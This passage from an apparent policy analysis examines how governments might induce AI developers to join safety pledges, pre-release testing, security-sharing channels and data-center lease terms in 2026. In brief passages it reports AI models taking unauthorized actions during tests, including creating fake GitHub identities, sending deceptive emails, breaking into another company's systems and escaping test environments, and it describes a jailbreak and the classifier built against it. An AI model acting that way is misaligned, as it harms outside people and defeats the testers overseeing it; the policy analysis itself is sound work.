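| Amazon and Meta | Joined the Frontier Model Forum ten months after its founding | None known |
| Amazon and Microsoft | Attended the Accord lunch but did not sign | None reported |
| Apple | Did not attend the lunch | None reported |
| Meta | Had no government testing agreement in June 2026 | None reported; said it hoped to sign soon |
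| Meta | Refused the EU Code of Practice in 2025 | Legal uncertainty |

Microsoft does not seem to object to the Accord's aims. Two weeks before the lunch, Nadella said that advanced AI must remain under human control, as reported by Compton (2026), in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*. After the lunch he published a long post calling for independent audits, disclosure of incidents and an emergency brake that could stop a model in the middle of a task. Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models* gives the details. (It also says that Nadella missed the lunch, but several other reports place him there.)

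Nadella's proposals differ from the Accord mainly in who holds the controls. He wants the businesses that use a model to contain it regardless of what its developer promises, while the Accord relies on the developer's own team, auditor and board. Microsoft sells AI systems to businesses and might prefer that customers keep that control, but this is only a guess at why it didn't sign.

When a company doesn't explain why it refused to join, it is hard to know what inducement to offer. If Microsoft stayed out because its lawyers disliked the wording, an offer of cheap electricity would be wasted, and a redraft might bring it in without any inducement.

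### Why so many signed

When a pledge requires little, a developer gives up almost nothing by signing and gains almost nothing by staying outside, so by the condition from club theory, a day of good press can be enough reason to join. Wide membership of such a pledge is no evidence that an exclusive benefit attracted anyone, and it has at least three other possible explanations.

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment, and all three signed the Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects those disclosures with the promise that models will not hack into systems. A company with a recent accident has an obvious reputational reason to sign a safety document. But Amazon and Microsoft didn't sign, even though a good reputation is also valuable to them because they sell to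 cautious corporate customers.

Reputation also explains poorly how companies behaved after they signed. If it were a strong motive, they would presumably advertise the promises they had kept, yet the average signatory of the 2023 commitments earned only about half marks in a study that scored public disclosure. My best guess is that a signing ceremony attracts far more attention than an audit a year later, so companies improve their reputations much more by joining than by complying.

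Political pressure from Washington can explain only part of the record. The White House negotiated the 2023 commitments, and in 2026 the president signed the Accord beside the executives. Some of them had reason to want his goodwill, including Anthropic's, because the government had blacklisted the company earlier that year. But the Forum was an industry initiative, and companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates joined at Seoul. For the Accord, political pressure better explains why executives attended than why they signed, since Bezos and Nadella left the president's lunch without signing and no penalty for either of their companies has come to light.

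Fear of regulation looks like a strong explanation for Meta, given Zuckerberg's part in the Accord. In a phone call with Trump in the week of 17 August, he objected to a proposed national AI regulator, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which cites Business Insider. He argued that the regulator's members should share the president's light-touch approach, but did not ask Trump to drop the plan. About six weeks later, he had drafted a pledge under which companies check themselves.

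The threat was fairly mild at the time. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) points out that both models of regulator the administration was considering would have left industry in charge. Companies had more to fear from later governments. Three days after the signing, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic-controlled Congress. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, also expected Congress to legislate on AI safety eventually, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*.

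The administration had not settled its own policy either. Its task force adopted a charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the last of the Accord's deadlines. Signatories that meet their deadlines will have working controls to show when officials are deciding whether to require any.

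This explanation fits Anthropic and OpenAI poorly. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both pushed for government guardrails, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. They may have signed because they hoped the Accord would lead to a law. The Accord leaves room for legislation without asking for any, so its wording suits both camps.

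The two camps do share an interest in what a future law says. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* lists the White House commitments among the existing building blocks of a national safety framework. If lawmakers build on voluntary standards, the companies that wrote those standards will find the law easier to comply with. The Accord's regular meetings could therefore give its members a valuable advantage over outsiders. It is hard to say how exclusive that advantage is, because Amazon and Microsoft already meet four of the six signatories in the Frontier Model Forum and can lobby Congress directly.

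### What better evidence would look like

Comparing the four arrangements by size would be a misleading way to judge how exclusive benefits affect membership. The White House commitments attracted sixteen companies and the Seoul commitments twenty, though neither reserved any benefits for members. The Forum, which does offer exclusive benefits, had six members after its 2024 enlargement because it is for frontier developers, and there are few of those.

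A fair test of exclusive benefits needs a developer that refused a constraint, was offered an exclusive benefit, and then accepted the same constraint. Meta's entry into the Forum comes closest, but nobody outside the company knows whether the benefits persuaded it to join, and Meta had already made similar promises at the White House.

A good place to try an inducement would be on promises that companies have made but can't yet show they have kept. For example, a government could offer a benefit only to developers that let an inspector verify how they protect their model weights. Most of the sixteen signatories had disclosed nothing that earned a score on this promise, so a rise in verified protection after the offer would be much better evidence that the inducement worked than more signatures would be.

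## Government testing before release

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before its public release. When that body is a government, the developer accepts a constraint by handing over an unreleased model and perhaps delaying its launch, and it benefits by learning what government experts found.

CAISI is the main tester in the United States. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, and announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), at the same time. By October 2026, CAISI had become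 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### From handover to findings

The administration has not disclosed the terms of its agreements, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, but official descriptions give most of the sequence.

The developer first gives CAISI access to a model, often without its full safeguards. With them in place, the model might refuse to write an attack program, and testers wouldn't learn whether it could write one for someone who got around the safeguards. They can also examine the safeguards by trying to make the protected model misbehave.

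The tests focus on cybersecurity, biological weapons and chemical weapons. Specialists from other agencies can join through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. In a classified setting, they can presumably use information about real weapons and attacks that most of the company's staff aren't cleared to see.

The testers then tell the developer what they found. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims of the agreements, so the developer decides what to fix. The announcement mentions no power to block a release. The agreements also cover assessment after release, which lets CAISI examine the product customers actually get.

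The public now sees very little of this. CAISI used to publish some of its assessments, but in June 2026 administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to stop while they carried out a new executive order. They also had it take down its announcement of the May agreements, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times.

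Testing a model without its safeguards has risks of its own. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet and turned off important cyber safeguards. Nolan reported that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. AISI traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviors and is building new network controls. A developer that gives a government an unprotected model therefore risks news coverage of its product if a test goes wrong.

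### Section 3 of the executive order

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days from 2 June 2026 to design a more formal process for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Section 3 describes how it should work:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines when a model's result on the classified benchmark makes it a "covered frontier model".
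2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will count.
3. If the model does count, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

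News reports often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release, but under the order they come before the release to trusted partners. The public might get the model later still. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, and the Commerce Department, CAISI's home, has only a consulting role. (A separate section of the order sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.)

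Section 3 also cannot be read to authorize a mandatory license, preclearance or permit. This limit applies only to that section, and ten days later officials used a different power, export controls, against Anthropic. Under a standard clause at the end, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer whose review took 40 days could not sue under it.

Officials had finished the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and discussed it with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that they planned to give the details only to companies taking part in the process. The threshold for a covered model is classified, and officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework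 behind closed doors* (2026). *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected that secret, voluntary rules cannot regulate such an important technology.

Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed sources. According to Nolan, it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, though one person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined those capabilities or risks. Administration officials from more than one agency would carry out the review.

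Two of the reported terms would make joining more burdensome. The government wants models as close to launch-ready as possible, so a developer can't use much of the 30 days to finish its product. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment where the company's own employees have limited access to it. Developers use their best models in their own research, so the review could slow work on the next model as well as delay sales. It would still be a much smaller setback than stopping development for a month.

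The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer could then avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, the one kind of release that nobody can take back. Few leading developers would give away their best model to save 30 days, but a developer that is behind and already inclined towards open release has less reason to join. Some open-weight developers, however, worry that customers will prefer closed models they regard as "government-approved".

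### What the tests are worth to a developer

Developers publicly praise government testing, though a company would probably praise any agreement it had just signed. When Microsoft signed a testing agreement in May, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the work would help assess safeguards and reduce risks to national security and public safety, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. She also called rigorous testing essential to trust in advanced AI.

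OpenAI's lobbying is better evidence, because companies seldom lobby for their inspector to have a bigger budget. In June it called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the unit was capable of sophisticated testing. In August the company asked the administration to put Commerce's specialists at the center of any cybersecurity testing, according to Khaleej Times. However, OpenAI made both requests when security agencies were gaining control over model evaluation, and analysts expected those agencies to be quicker to hold a model back. So OpenAI prefers CAISI to the security agencies, the likely alternative, but might still prefer no government tests at all.

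Government testers' expertise is only partly exclusive. Large developers employ strong security researchers and can hire private testers, as Meta did when it had the firm Irregular evaluate the cyber skills of Muse Spark 1.1. (Because of a configuration mistake during that test, the model reached the internet and broke into another company's systems.) Developers also keep control over private testing, since they can limit the testers' access or stop using them.

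Government testing is harder to replace when assessing a danger requires classified information. No company can buy classified intelligence about how foreign hackers work or which step in making a chemical weapon is the hardest. But secrecy also makes the test results less useful to the developer, which may learn that its model crossed the NSA's threshold without learning which result put it there. Its engineers would then have little idea what to change.

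Early warning, which can let a developer fix flaws before attackers exploit them, has the clearest record of practical value. In 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and said it had fixed them within one business day.

The best-known fix of 2026 began outside government, when researchers at Amazon reported a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, and CAISI's role was to test it. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

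Whether the official testers missed something important is disputed. Anthropic said that its own staff, the US government, AISI and outside organizations had all tested Fable 5 before launch and that none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats the safeguards broadly. It called the reported technique narrow, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public and that other available models could also find.

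Anthropic used the test results to reassure customers, stating in its announcement of Fable 5's return that CAISI's researchers found the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". A hospital or bank choosing a supplier might give that some weight. But as long as CAISI publishes nothing, customers learn its findings only from the developers, who have no reason to share the bad ones.

### Did Meta sign?

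Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without a testing agreement. Herald Business reported that observers considered the model broadly competitive with its main rivals' latest models, so Meta was a holdout near the front of the field. Officials had pressed the company confidentially by email before the New York Times reported the request on 23 June. Ben Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, called such approaches "standard practice" for CAISI.

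Meta said at the time that it hoped to sign soon, but neither it nor the department appears to have announced a signature since. Meta attended the White House meeting on 4 August, and Nolan reported that the companies there agreed to the new framework. The framework is separate from a CAISI agreement, and its terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell what Meta has promised to submit or whether it has submitted anything.

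If Meta did change its position, pressure is a better explanation than benefit. Nobody has reported that Meta was offered anything its rivals didn't already have. CAISI's tests had been available to other companies since 2024, and evidently that hadn't persuaded Meta to sign quickly. The request became public eleven days after the government's order to Anthropic, when any developer could see the value of being on good terms with the officials who issue such orders. Meta was presumably also uncomfortable being the only major US developer that hadn't signed.

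Meta may instead have wanted an agreement all along and been bargaining over confidentiality or some other term. If so, a better-drafted agreement might have brought it in sooner than a reward or a threat would have.

### Why taking part did not protect Anthropic

Anthropic had cooperated with government testers since 2024. On 12 June 2026 it received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic complied, but argued that one narrow jailbreak should not justify a recall.

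According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July after an absence of nearly three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the negotiations had made "significant progress" and that Anthropic was committed to working with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments.

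In late June the White House also told OpenAI, the other participant since 2024, not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) describes a request to limit the model to vetted partners. Sam Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim called the episode the clearest sign yet of a licensing regime. He was glad that the government had acted, though it had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release.

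The White House acted in both cases because of cyber risk, so the models' capabilities explain the restrictions better than their developers' participation in testing does. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, but OpenAI's experience suggests that the dispute does not fully explain the restrictions. But the two cases show that a developer can submit to testing and still be unable to sell its model for weeks.

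OpenAI's delay was probably less disruptive because it came before launch, when few customers depended on the model, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using. Any developer would benefit from a test that reliably revealed the government's objections in the weeks before launch. Government testing of Fable 5 before its launch did not provide this benefit.

Taking part may still have shortened Anthropic's absence from the market, because CAISI already knew the model and could test the fix quickly. There is no similar case of a non-participant to compare it with.

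### Who the testers answer to

The Fable dispute also showed that a developer can satisfy one part of the government and not another, so passing a test is worth less when the agency running it does not decide what restrictions to impose. If Anthropic's account is right, CAISI thought highly of the same safeguards whose weakness had led other officials to impose export controls.

CAISI has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has filled in since then. As of May, the center also lacked permanent legal standing, so an administration could reorganize it without Congress's approval.

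On 12 October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials of the center would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials said anonymously that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others expect that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

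A tester close to the president could get a participating developer a better hearing in Washington, but it would be less convincing to customers abroad. A developer out of favor with the White House, as Anthropic has been for much of 2026, would also have more reason to worry about what the testers pass on.

A simpler problem is that the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. If it split all of that evenly among the five developers known to have agreements, it could spend $2 million on each. Unless the budget grows, each new member leaves less testing for the others, just as each new member of a tennis club leaves less court time for the rest.

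### What the government could keep from a holdout

The government wants to test holdouts' models too, but it has some choice about what a developer gets in return.

| Benefit | Can a developer get it elsewhere? | Can the government withhold it from a holdout? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert testers | Partly, from private firms | Yes, but it wants to test every strong model |
| Classified knowledge of threats | Hardly, except from another government | Yes |
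| Early warning of flaws | Partly, from its own staff or outside researchers | Yes, but the flaw might then stay open |
| Credibility with customers | Partly, from private evaluators | Yes, since a holdout has no test to cite |
| Goodwill in Washington | Yes, through other forms of cooperation | Only in part |

Early warning works best of the five but makes a poor exclusive benefit. If officials learned that a holdout's model could help someone attack a power grid, they would have to tell the company, because withholding the warning would leave the public in danger. Classified knowledge is easier to reserve for members, but its value depends on how much officials are willing to explain, and so far they have made few promises.

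Procedural guarantees might be the best benefit to reserve for participants. The government could give them a fixed date by which the review ends and written reasons for any objection, while a holdout would risk getting a letter like the one Anthropic received. Neither guarantee would burden the government much, and together they would address the problem that hurt Anthropic most. A developer that expects one three-week shutdown in the next few years might accept several weeks of testing to avoid it.

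Such terms would also give members a reason to comply after joining, because each new model needs a new review. A company that submitted a weaker model than it later sold could lose the fixed date for its next release, and CAISI's assessments after release could reveal the difference. But a deadline that officials can ignore would be of little use to developers. Since the executive order gives developers no enforceable rights, the deadline would have to be set in a contract or a statute.

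## Threat intelligence and state help with security

Some of the agencies that review AI models also spy on foreign hackers, so they may know both how dangerous a model is and who is trying to steal it. A developer can hire security engineers and guards and buy reports on hacking groups from private firms, but some kinds of help come only from a state.

Classified warnings are the best example. An intelligence agency with access to a foreign spy service's computers might learn which developer the service plans to attack and which software flaw it plans to use. A private firm is more likely to learn of an attack from the victims, when the weights may already have been stolen.

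States can also vet a developer's staff more thoroughly than the developer can. An employer can check references and criminal records, but it can't search intelligence files for contacts with foreign spies. Government specialists who know how other states bug buildings and tamper with hardware can point out weaknesses in a data center. Counter-intelligence, the work of finding and stopping spies, depends on legal powers that companies lack. For example, the FBI can get a warrant to find out who a suspected employee works for.

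### Which attackers a developer can stop alone

How much a developer needs this help depends on the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research organization RAND (2024) and based partly on interviews with 32 experts, defines five security levels. According to the summary in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can stop criminal syndicates or dishonest insiders. A developer at level 5 could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the world's most capable hacking institutions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes these institutions' expertise as years ahead of what is publicly known.

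A developer almost certainly needs state help to reach level 5, because it can't test its defenses against secret attack methods without someone who knows them. At level 4, where it might face state hackers but not a state's best effort, help would be valuable but perhaps not essential. Up to level 3, money and good staff should be enough. These cut-offs are a judgment, since RAND's report covers only what developers can do themselves. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the report's lead author, Nevo, has since proposed a national effort to reach that level, which suggests he doesn't expect developers to get there alone.

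No leading developer appears to have announced in 2026 which security level it has reached. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk knew of no public statements either and gave only a personal estimate, adding that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. Developers have a good reason not to publish their level, because attackers could use it to judge how much effort they need. But without that information, outsiders can't judge which developer most needs help.

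Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, are also worth stealing, and a later RAND report applies five security levels to them. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a company can keep them in one place and watch for large transfers, but an engineer can memorize an insight and leave with it. Personnel vetting is therefore probably more useful for protecting insights than for protecting weights.

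### Four channels

| Channel | What it offers | Who takes part | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA Super Intelligence Security Center | Knowledge of threats, security guidance | Industry, national laboratories, universities | Running |
| AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) | Exchange of warnings among companies and with government | Not settled | No known opening date |
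| Gold Eagle | Checked reports of software flaws | AI developers, infrastructure companies, open-source groups | Running since July 2026 |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Information on attacks, model flaws and dangerous capabilities | The Forum's six members | Running since March 2025 |

None of the four is known to offer developers vetting or help securing their buildings. SecurityWeek reported that the NSA founded its center, originally called the AI Security Center, after a study drew attention to the theft and sabotage of AI models. However, the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* gives the center's purpose as the secure use of AI in national security systems and by defense contractors, so a developer with no military business may get less from it. Developers might get more from a June 2026 directive that told intelligence and defense agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships"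 with industry, according to Defense One (2026).

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed the AI-ISAC. Banks and utilities already have centers of this kind, but this would be the first for a technology rather than a sector. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said a draft plan was still circulating within the government and he had no timeline, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He wanted to get it right so that industry would not feel the need to build a parallel group later. By then, the Forum's members had had their own agreement for ten months.

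Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse that section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 called for. It handles flaws that AI models find in other people's software, such as the software on a hospital's network. It checks that a reported flaw is real, removes duplicates and passes the result to the software's supplier through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first.

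A developer that contributes to Gold Eagle mostly helps others. It benefits from patches to software it uses, but the clearinghouse is not designed to warn it of attempts to steal its model. It also wouldn't make sense to keep patches from outsiders, since that would leave their systems open to attack. The White House hasn't named the participants. CNA's *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reported that they include developers of open-source models and listed Meta among the few US companies that offer such models. Meta may therefore have been part of Gold Eagle while it was still a holdout from government testing.

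The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the most clearly exclusive of the four because it restricts sharing to member firms, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members can exchange ways of getting around a model's safeguards, information about attackers, and evidence that a model has dangerous capabilities. The Forum's own *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, but outsiders can't check how useful the information was.

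### Copying a model through its outputs

A rival can copy much of what a model does without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Many uses are legitimate, but a company can also violate the teacher's terms of service by collecting answers on a huge scale. The Forum's director warned Congress in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) that the student acquires the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards. If the company then publishes the student, criminals can use it too.

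Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying by Chinese competitors. A copier could spread its questions over several providers so that none of them sees anything unusual. If the providers compared records, they might notice that one customer was behind many accounts.

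Each new member adds records, so this benefit grows with membership. Members also have a reason to want the holdout to join, since a copier they have all blocked can still learn from the holdout's model. The Forum's defenses have this gap because xAI signed the Accord but isn't one of the Forum's six members.

Legal uncertainty limits what companies share. FDD (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, says uncertainty about antitrust law has made AI firms cautious about cooperating against distillation. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that monitor their systems and exchange warnings, but as of November, it was due to expire in December. If it lapses, belonging to any sharing group becomes riskier and so less attractive.

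### How suppliers keep outsiders out

A government controls classified information mainly by limiting who may read it. Officials investigate a person before granting a clearance, and a company can't clear its own staff. Even someone with a clearance gets only the secrets their work requires, a rule known as need-to-know. A briefing about hackers targeting one developer could go to three people there and nobody elsewhere.

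This makes classified warnings easy to reserve for members but awkward to use. A security chief might have to tell engineers to replace equipment without explaining why. The US also generally grants clearances only to citizens, which is a problem for laboratories that recruit internationally.

Contracts can limit the sharing of less sensitive information. The executive order applies nondisclosure and insider-risk requirements when a developer gives the government access to a covered model. Those requirements protect the developer's secrets, and a security program could also have the developer promise not to share what it learns from officials. Such promises are hard to enforce when an employee who knows the information moves to a rival.

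If a member breaks the coalition's terms, the government can stop briefing the member at once, but it can't take back advice the member has already built into its data center.

### Why withholding help is dangerous

Stolen weights are dangerous partly because a model is much cheaper to run than to train. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief can also use the model without restrictions or monitoring. A holdout with poor security therefore endangers everyone, including the coalition's members.

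Suppose, for illustration, that five developers have equally capable models, and that state help reduces each one's yearly chance of having its weights stolen from 20% to 2%. If all five get help, the chance that thieves obtain at least one of the models that year is about 10%. If four members get help and one holdout doesn't, it is about 26%. These figures assume that the thefts are independent, but in practice thieves would probably choose the weakest target, so protecting the members could send more attackers to the holdout.

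Withholding help could still be justified if it were likely to bring the holdout in. Let S be the harm that the holdout would prevent by accepting the coalition's constraint, D the expected harm from leaving it unprotected, and p the probability that withholding help persuades it to join. Assume that it would stay out if it got the help for free. Withholding is then better than helping unconditionally only if

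pS > (1 − p)D

If S and D are equal, the chance of success has to be better than even. No developer is known to have joined a safety coalition to get security help, so there is little basis for assuming such good odds. The holdout can also predict that a government afraid of theft will probably help it eventually, which makes the threat to withhold help less believable.

D is largest for a holdout at the frontier, which is also the developer the coalition most wants to recruit. It is small for a developer whose models are no better than those anyone can download. The help has little value to a developer that publishes its weights because, as RAND points out, there is no longer any point in securing particular copies.

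One reply is that basic warnings should go to everyone, while members get deeper help. This already happens to some extent. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory, open to any developer, on distillation by Chinese companies. The Forum also plans to try sharing information with frontier developers that aren't members. Deeper help, such as vetting hundreds of employees, is scarce. CISA was trying to rebuild its depleted staff in February, so some developers would have to wait. Putting members first does less damage than withholding help that officials could easily give to a holdout.

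That is a good answer for attacks by criminals, which a competent company can handle once someone warns it. It is much less convincing for attacks by states, because a developer needs the deeper help to reach level 5. A better rule might be to offer that help to any developer that accepts the security duties that go with it, such as vetting and inspections, even if it refuses the coalition's other terms. The help would then encourage better security, but the coalition could no longer use it to persuade developers to slow down.

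Another proposal would make the help even less exclusive. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that recommends giving AI the same government status as sectors like energy and banking, which would make a range of federal services and tools available. If the whole industry got that status, holdouts would presumably qualify too.

### What the help is worth after the incidents of 2026

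In the best-known incidents of 2026, developers' own AI agents escaped from tests, which intelligence about foreign hackers would not have prevented. Companies often disclosed these escapes weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Better monitoring of their own systems might help these developers more than a classified briefing.

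Attacks from outside are a stronger reason to want help. Meserole told Congress that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents in their operations. In November the FBI warned about ARTEX, an AI-driven attack framework. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) recounts that Nextgov's sources believed attackers had used it to break into an unclassified intelligence system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. As tools like this spread, weaker attackers will be able to do more, and defenses that were adequate in 2024 may soon be inadequate.

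The same breach gives developers a reason to be careful about what they tell the government. The attackers didn't reach classified systems, but a developer that describes its defenses to an agency still has to trust the agency to keep the description safe. A Mondaq legal analysis of the executive order advises developers to consider who will receive their information and what will protect their weights and trade secrets.

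A bigger limit on the inducement is that the developer would lose some of its lead and reputation in a theft, but most of the harm would fall on other people. Developers will therefore tend to value protection at less than it is worth to the public. Very strict security can also slow research. State help might persuade a developer to accept a few weeks of testing, but it is unlikely to make up for a long halt in development. Because protection is worth more to the public than to developers, the government has good reason to pay for the help and ask for few concessions in return.

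### Who would distrust the connection

Foreign customers might worry that a developer close to the NSA would let the agency see their data. They have some reason to worry, since former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the agency was collecting data from large US internet companies. Staff who oppose surveillance could also object. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance, which shows that a developer may accept a serious conflict with the government over the issue.

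Foreign researchers would have the most reason to fear vetting, especially after the export directive of June 2026 barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using two of the company's models. If vetting drove some of them to a holdout, the coalition would lose talent to a company it was trying to recruit.

A developer could reduce this distrust by getting most of its warnings from the Forum or a civilian agency and leaving classified matters to a few cleared employees. CISA would be the natural civilian agency, but Geller (2026) reported in November, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the White House had left CISA out of the task force.

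## Chips, electricity and federal land

Chips, electricity and building sites are the easiest benefits to keep from outsiders because they are physical. An electricity supplier can cut off a developer that breaks its promises, but officials can't take back a warning about hackers that they have already shared. While supplies are short, a developer that one supplier turns away may also wait a long time for another. Governments influence who gets these inputs through land leases, building permits and export licenses.

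Chips are harder to take back than electricity or federal land. Once a developer has bought chips, the seller can only refuse to sell it more, whereas a utility or landlord keeps some leverage over the developer for as long as it provides the power or land.

RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* compares 31 candidate sites and finds that energy, more than acreage, determines which ones are usable. Nearly all the candidates on federal land lack the generating capacity for a one-gigawatt data center. Energy infrastructure at that scale costs about as much as building the data center. A federal lease is therefore valuable mainly if it comes with power or quick permits.

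### The lease terms of January 2025

In his last week in office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) prints in full. It told the Defense and Energy departments to find at least three sites each, if possible, for data centers that could train frontier models. As far as the law and the national interest allowed, the leases had to include these terms:

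- Tenants would follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. The standards would protect everything on the site, including model weights.
- Whoever owned or operated the data center would sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. The memorandum would facilitate joint research and evaluations of models developed, run or stored there, to assess national-security and other significant risks.
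- Tenants would report who had invested in the site and its models, and limit the role of any investor the departments objected to on national-security grounds.
- Tenants would join the government in regular assessments of what their models meant for national security, and would offer it access to those models at market rates or better.

Other terms had little to do with safety. Tenants had to buy enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour, pay fair market value for the land, and buy some chips made in the United States or help a domestic factory qualify to make them. They also had to plan to offer spare computing power to small firms. The target was to start construction by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

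The evaluation term would have been a very small burden for OpenAI and Anthropic, since both already had testing agreements with the institute. It would have been a larger one for Meta and xAI, which had no such agreements. Even for them, the clean-power term was probably the bigger burden, because the memorandum gave the institute no authority to block a release.

The order also left out some developers. Only a data center's owner or operator had to sign the memorandum, and a different company could be training models there. An owner can't hand over its tenant's model for testing unless the tenant has agreed to that in its own contract.

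President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025. The Energy Department asked for bids on its four chosen sites between September and October of that year, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. None of those leases had to include Biden's terms, so nobody found out whether a holdout would have accepted testing in exchange for land.

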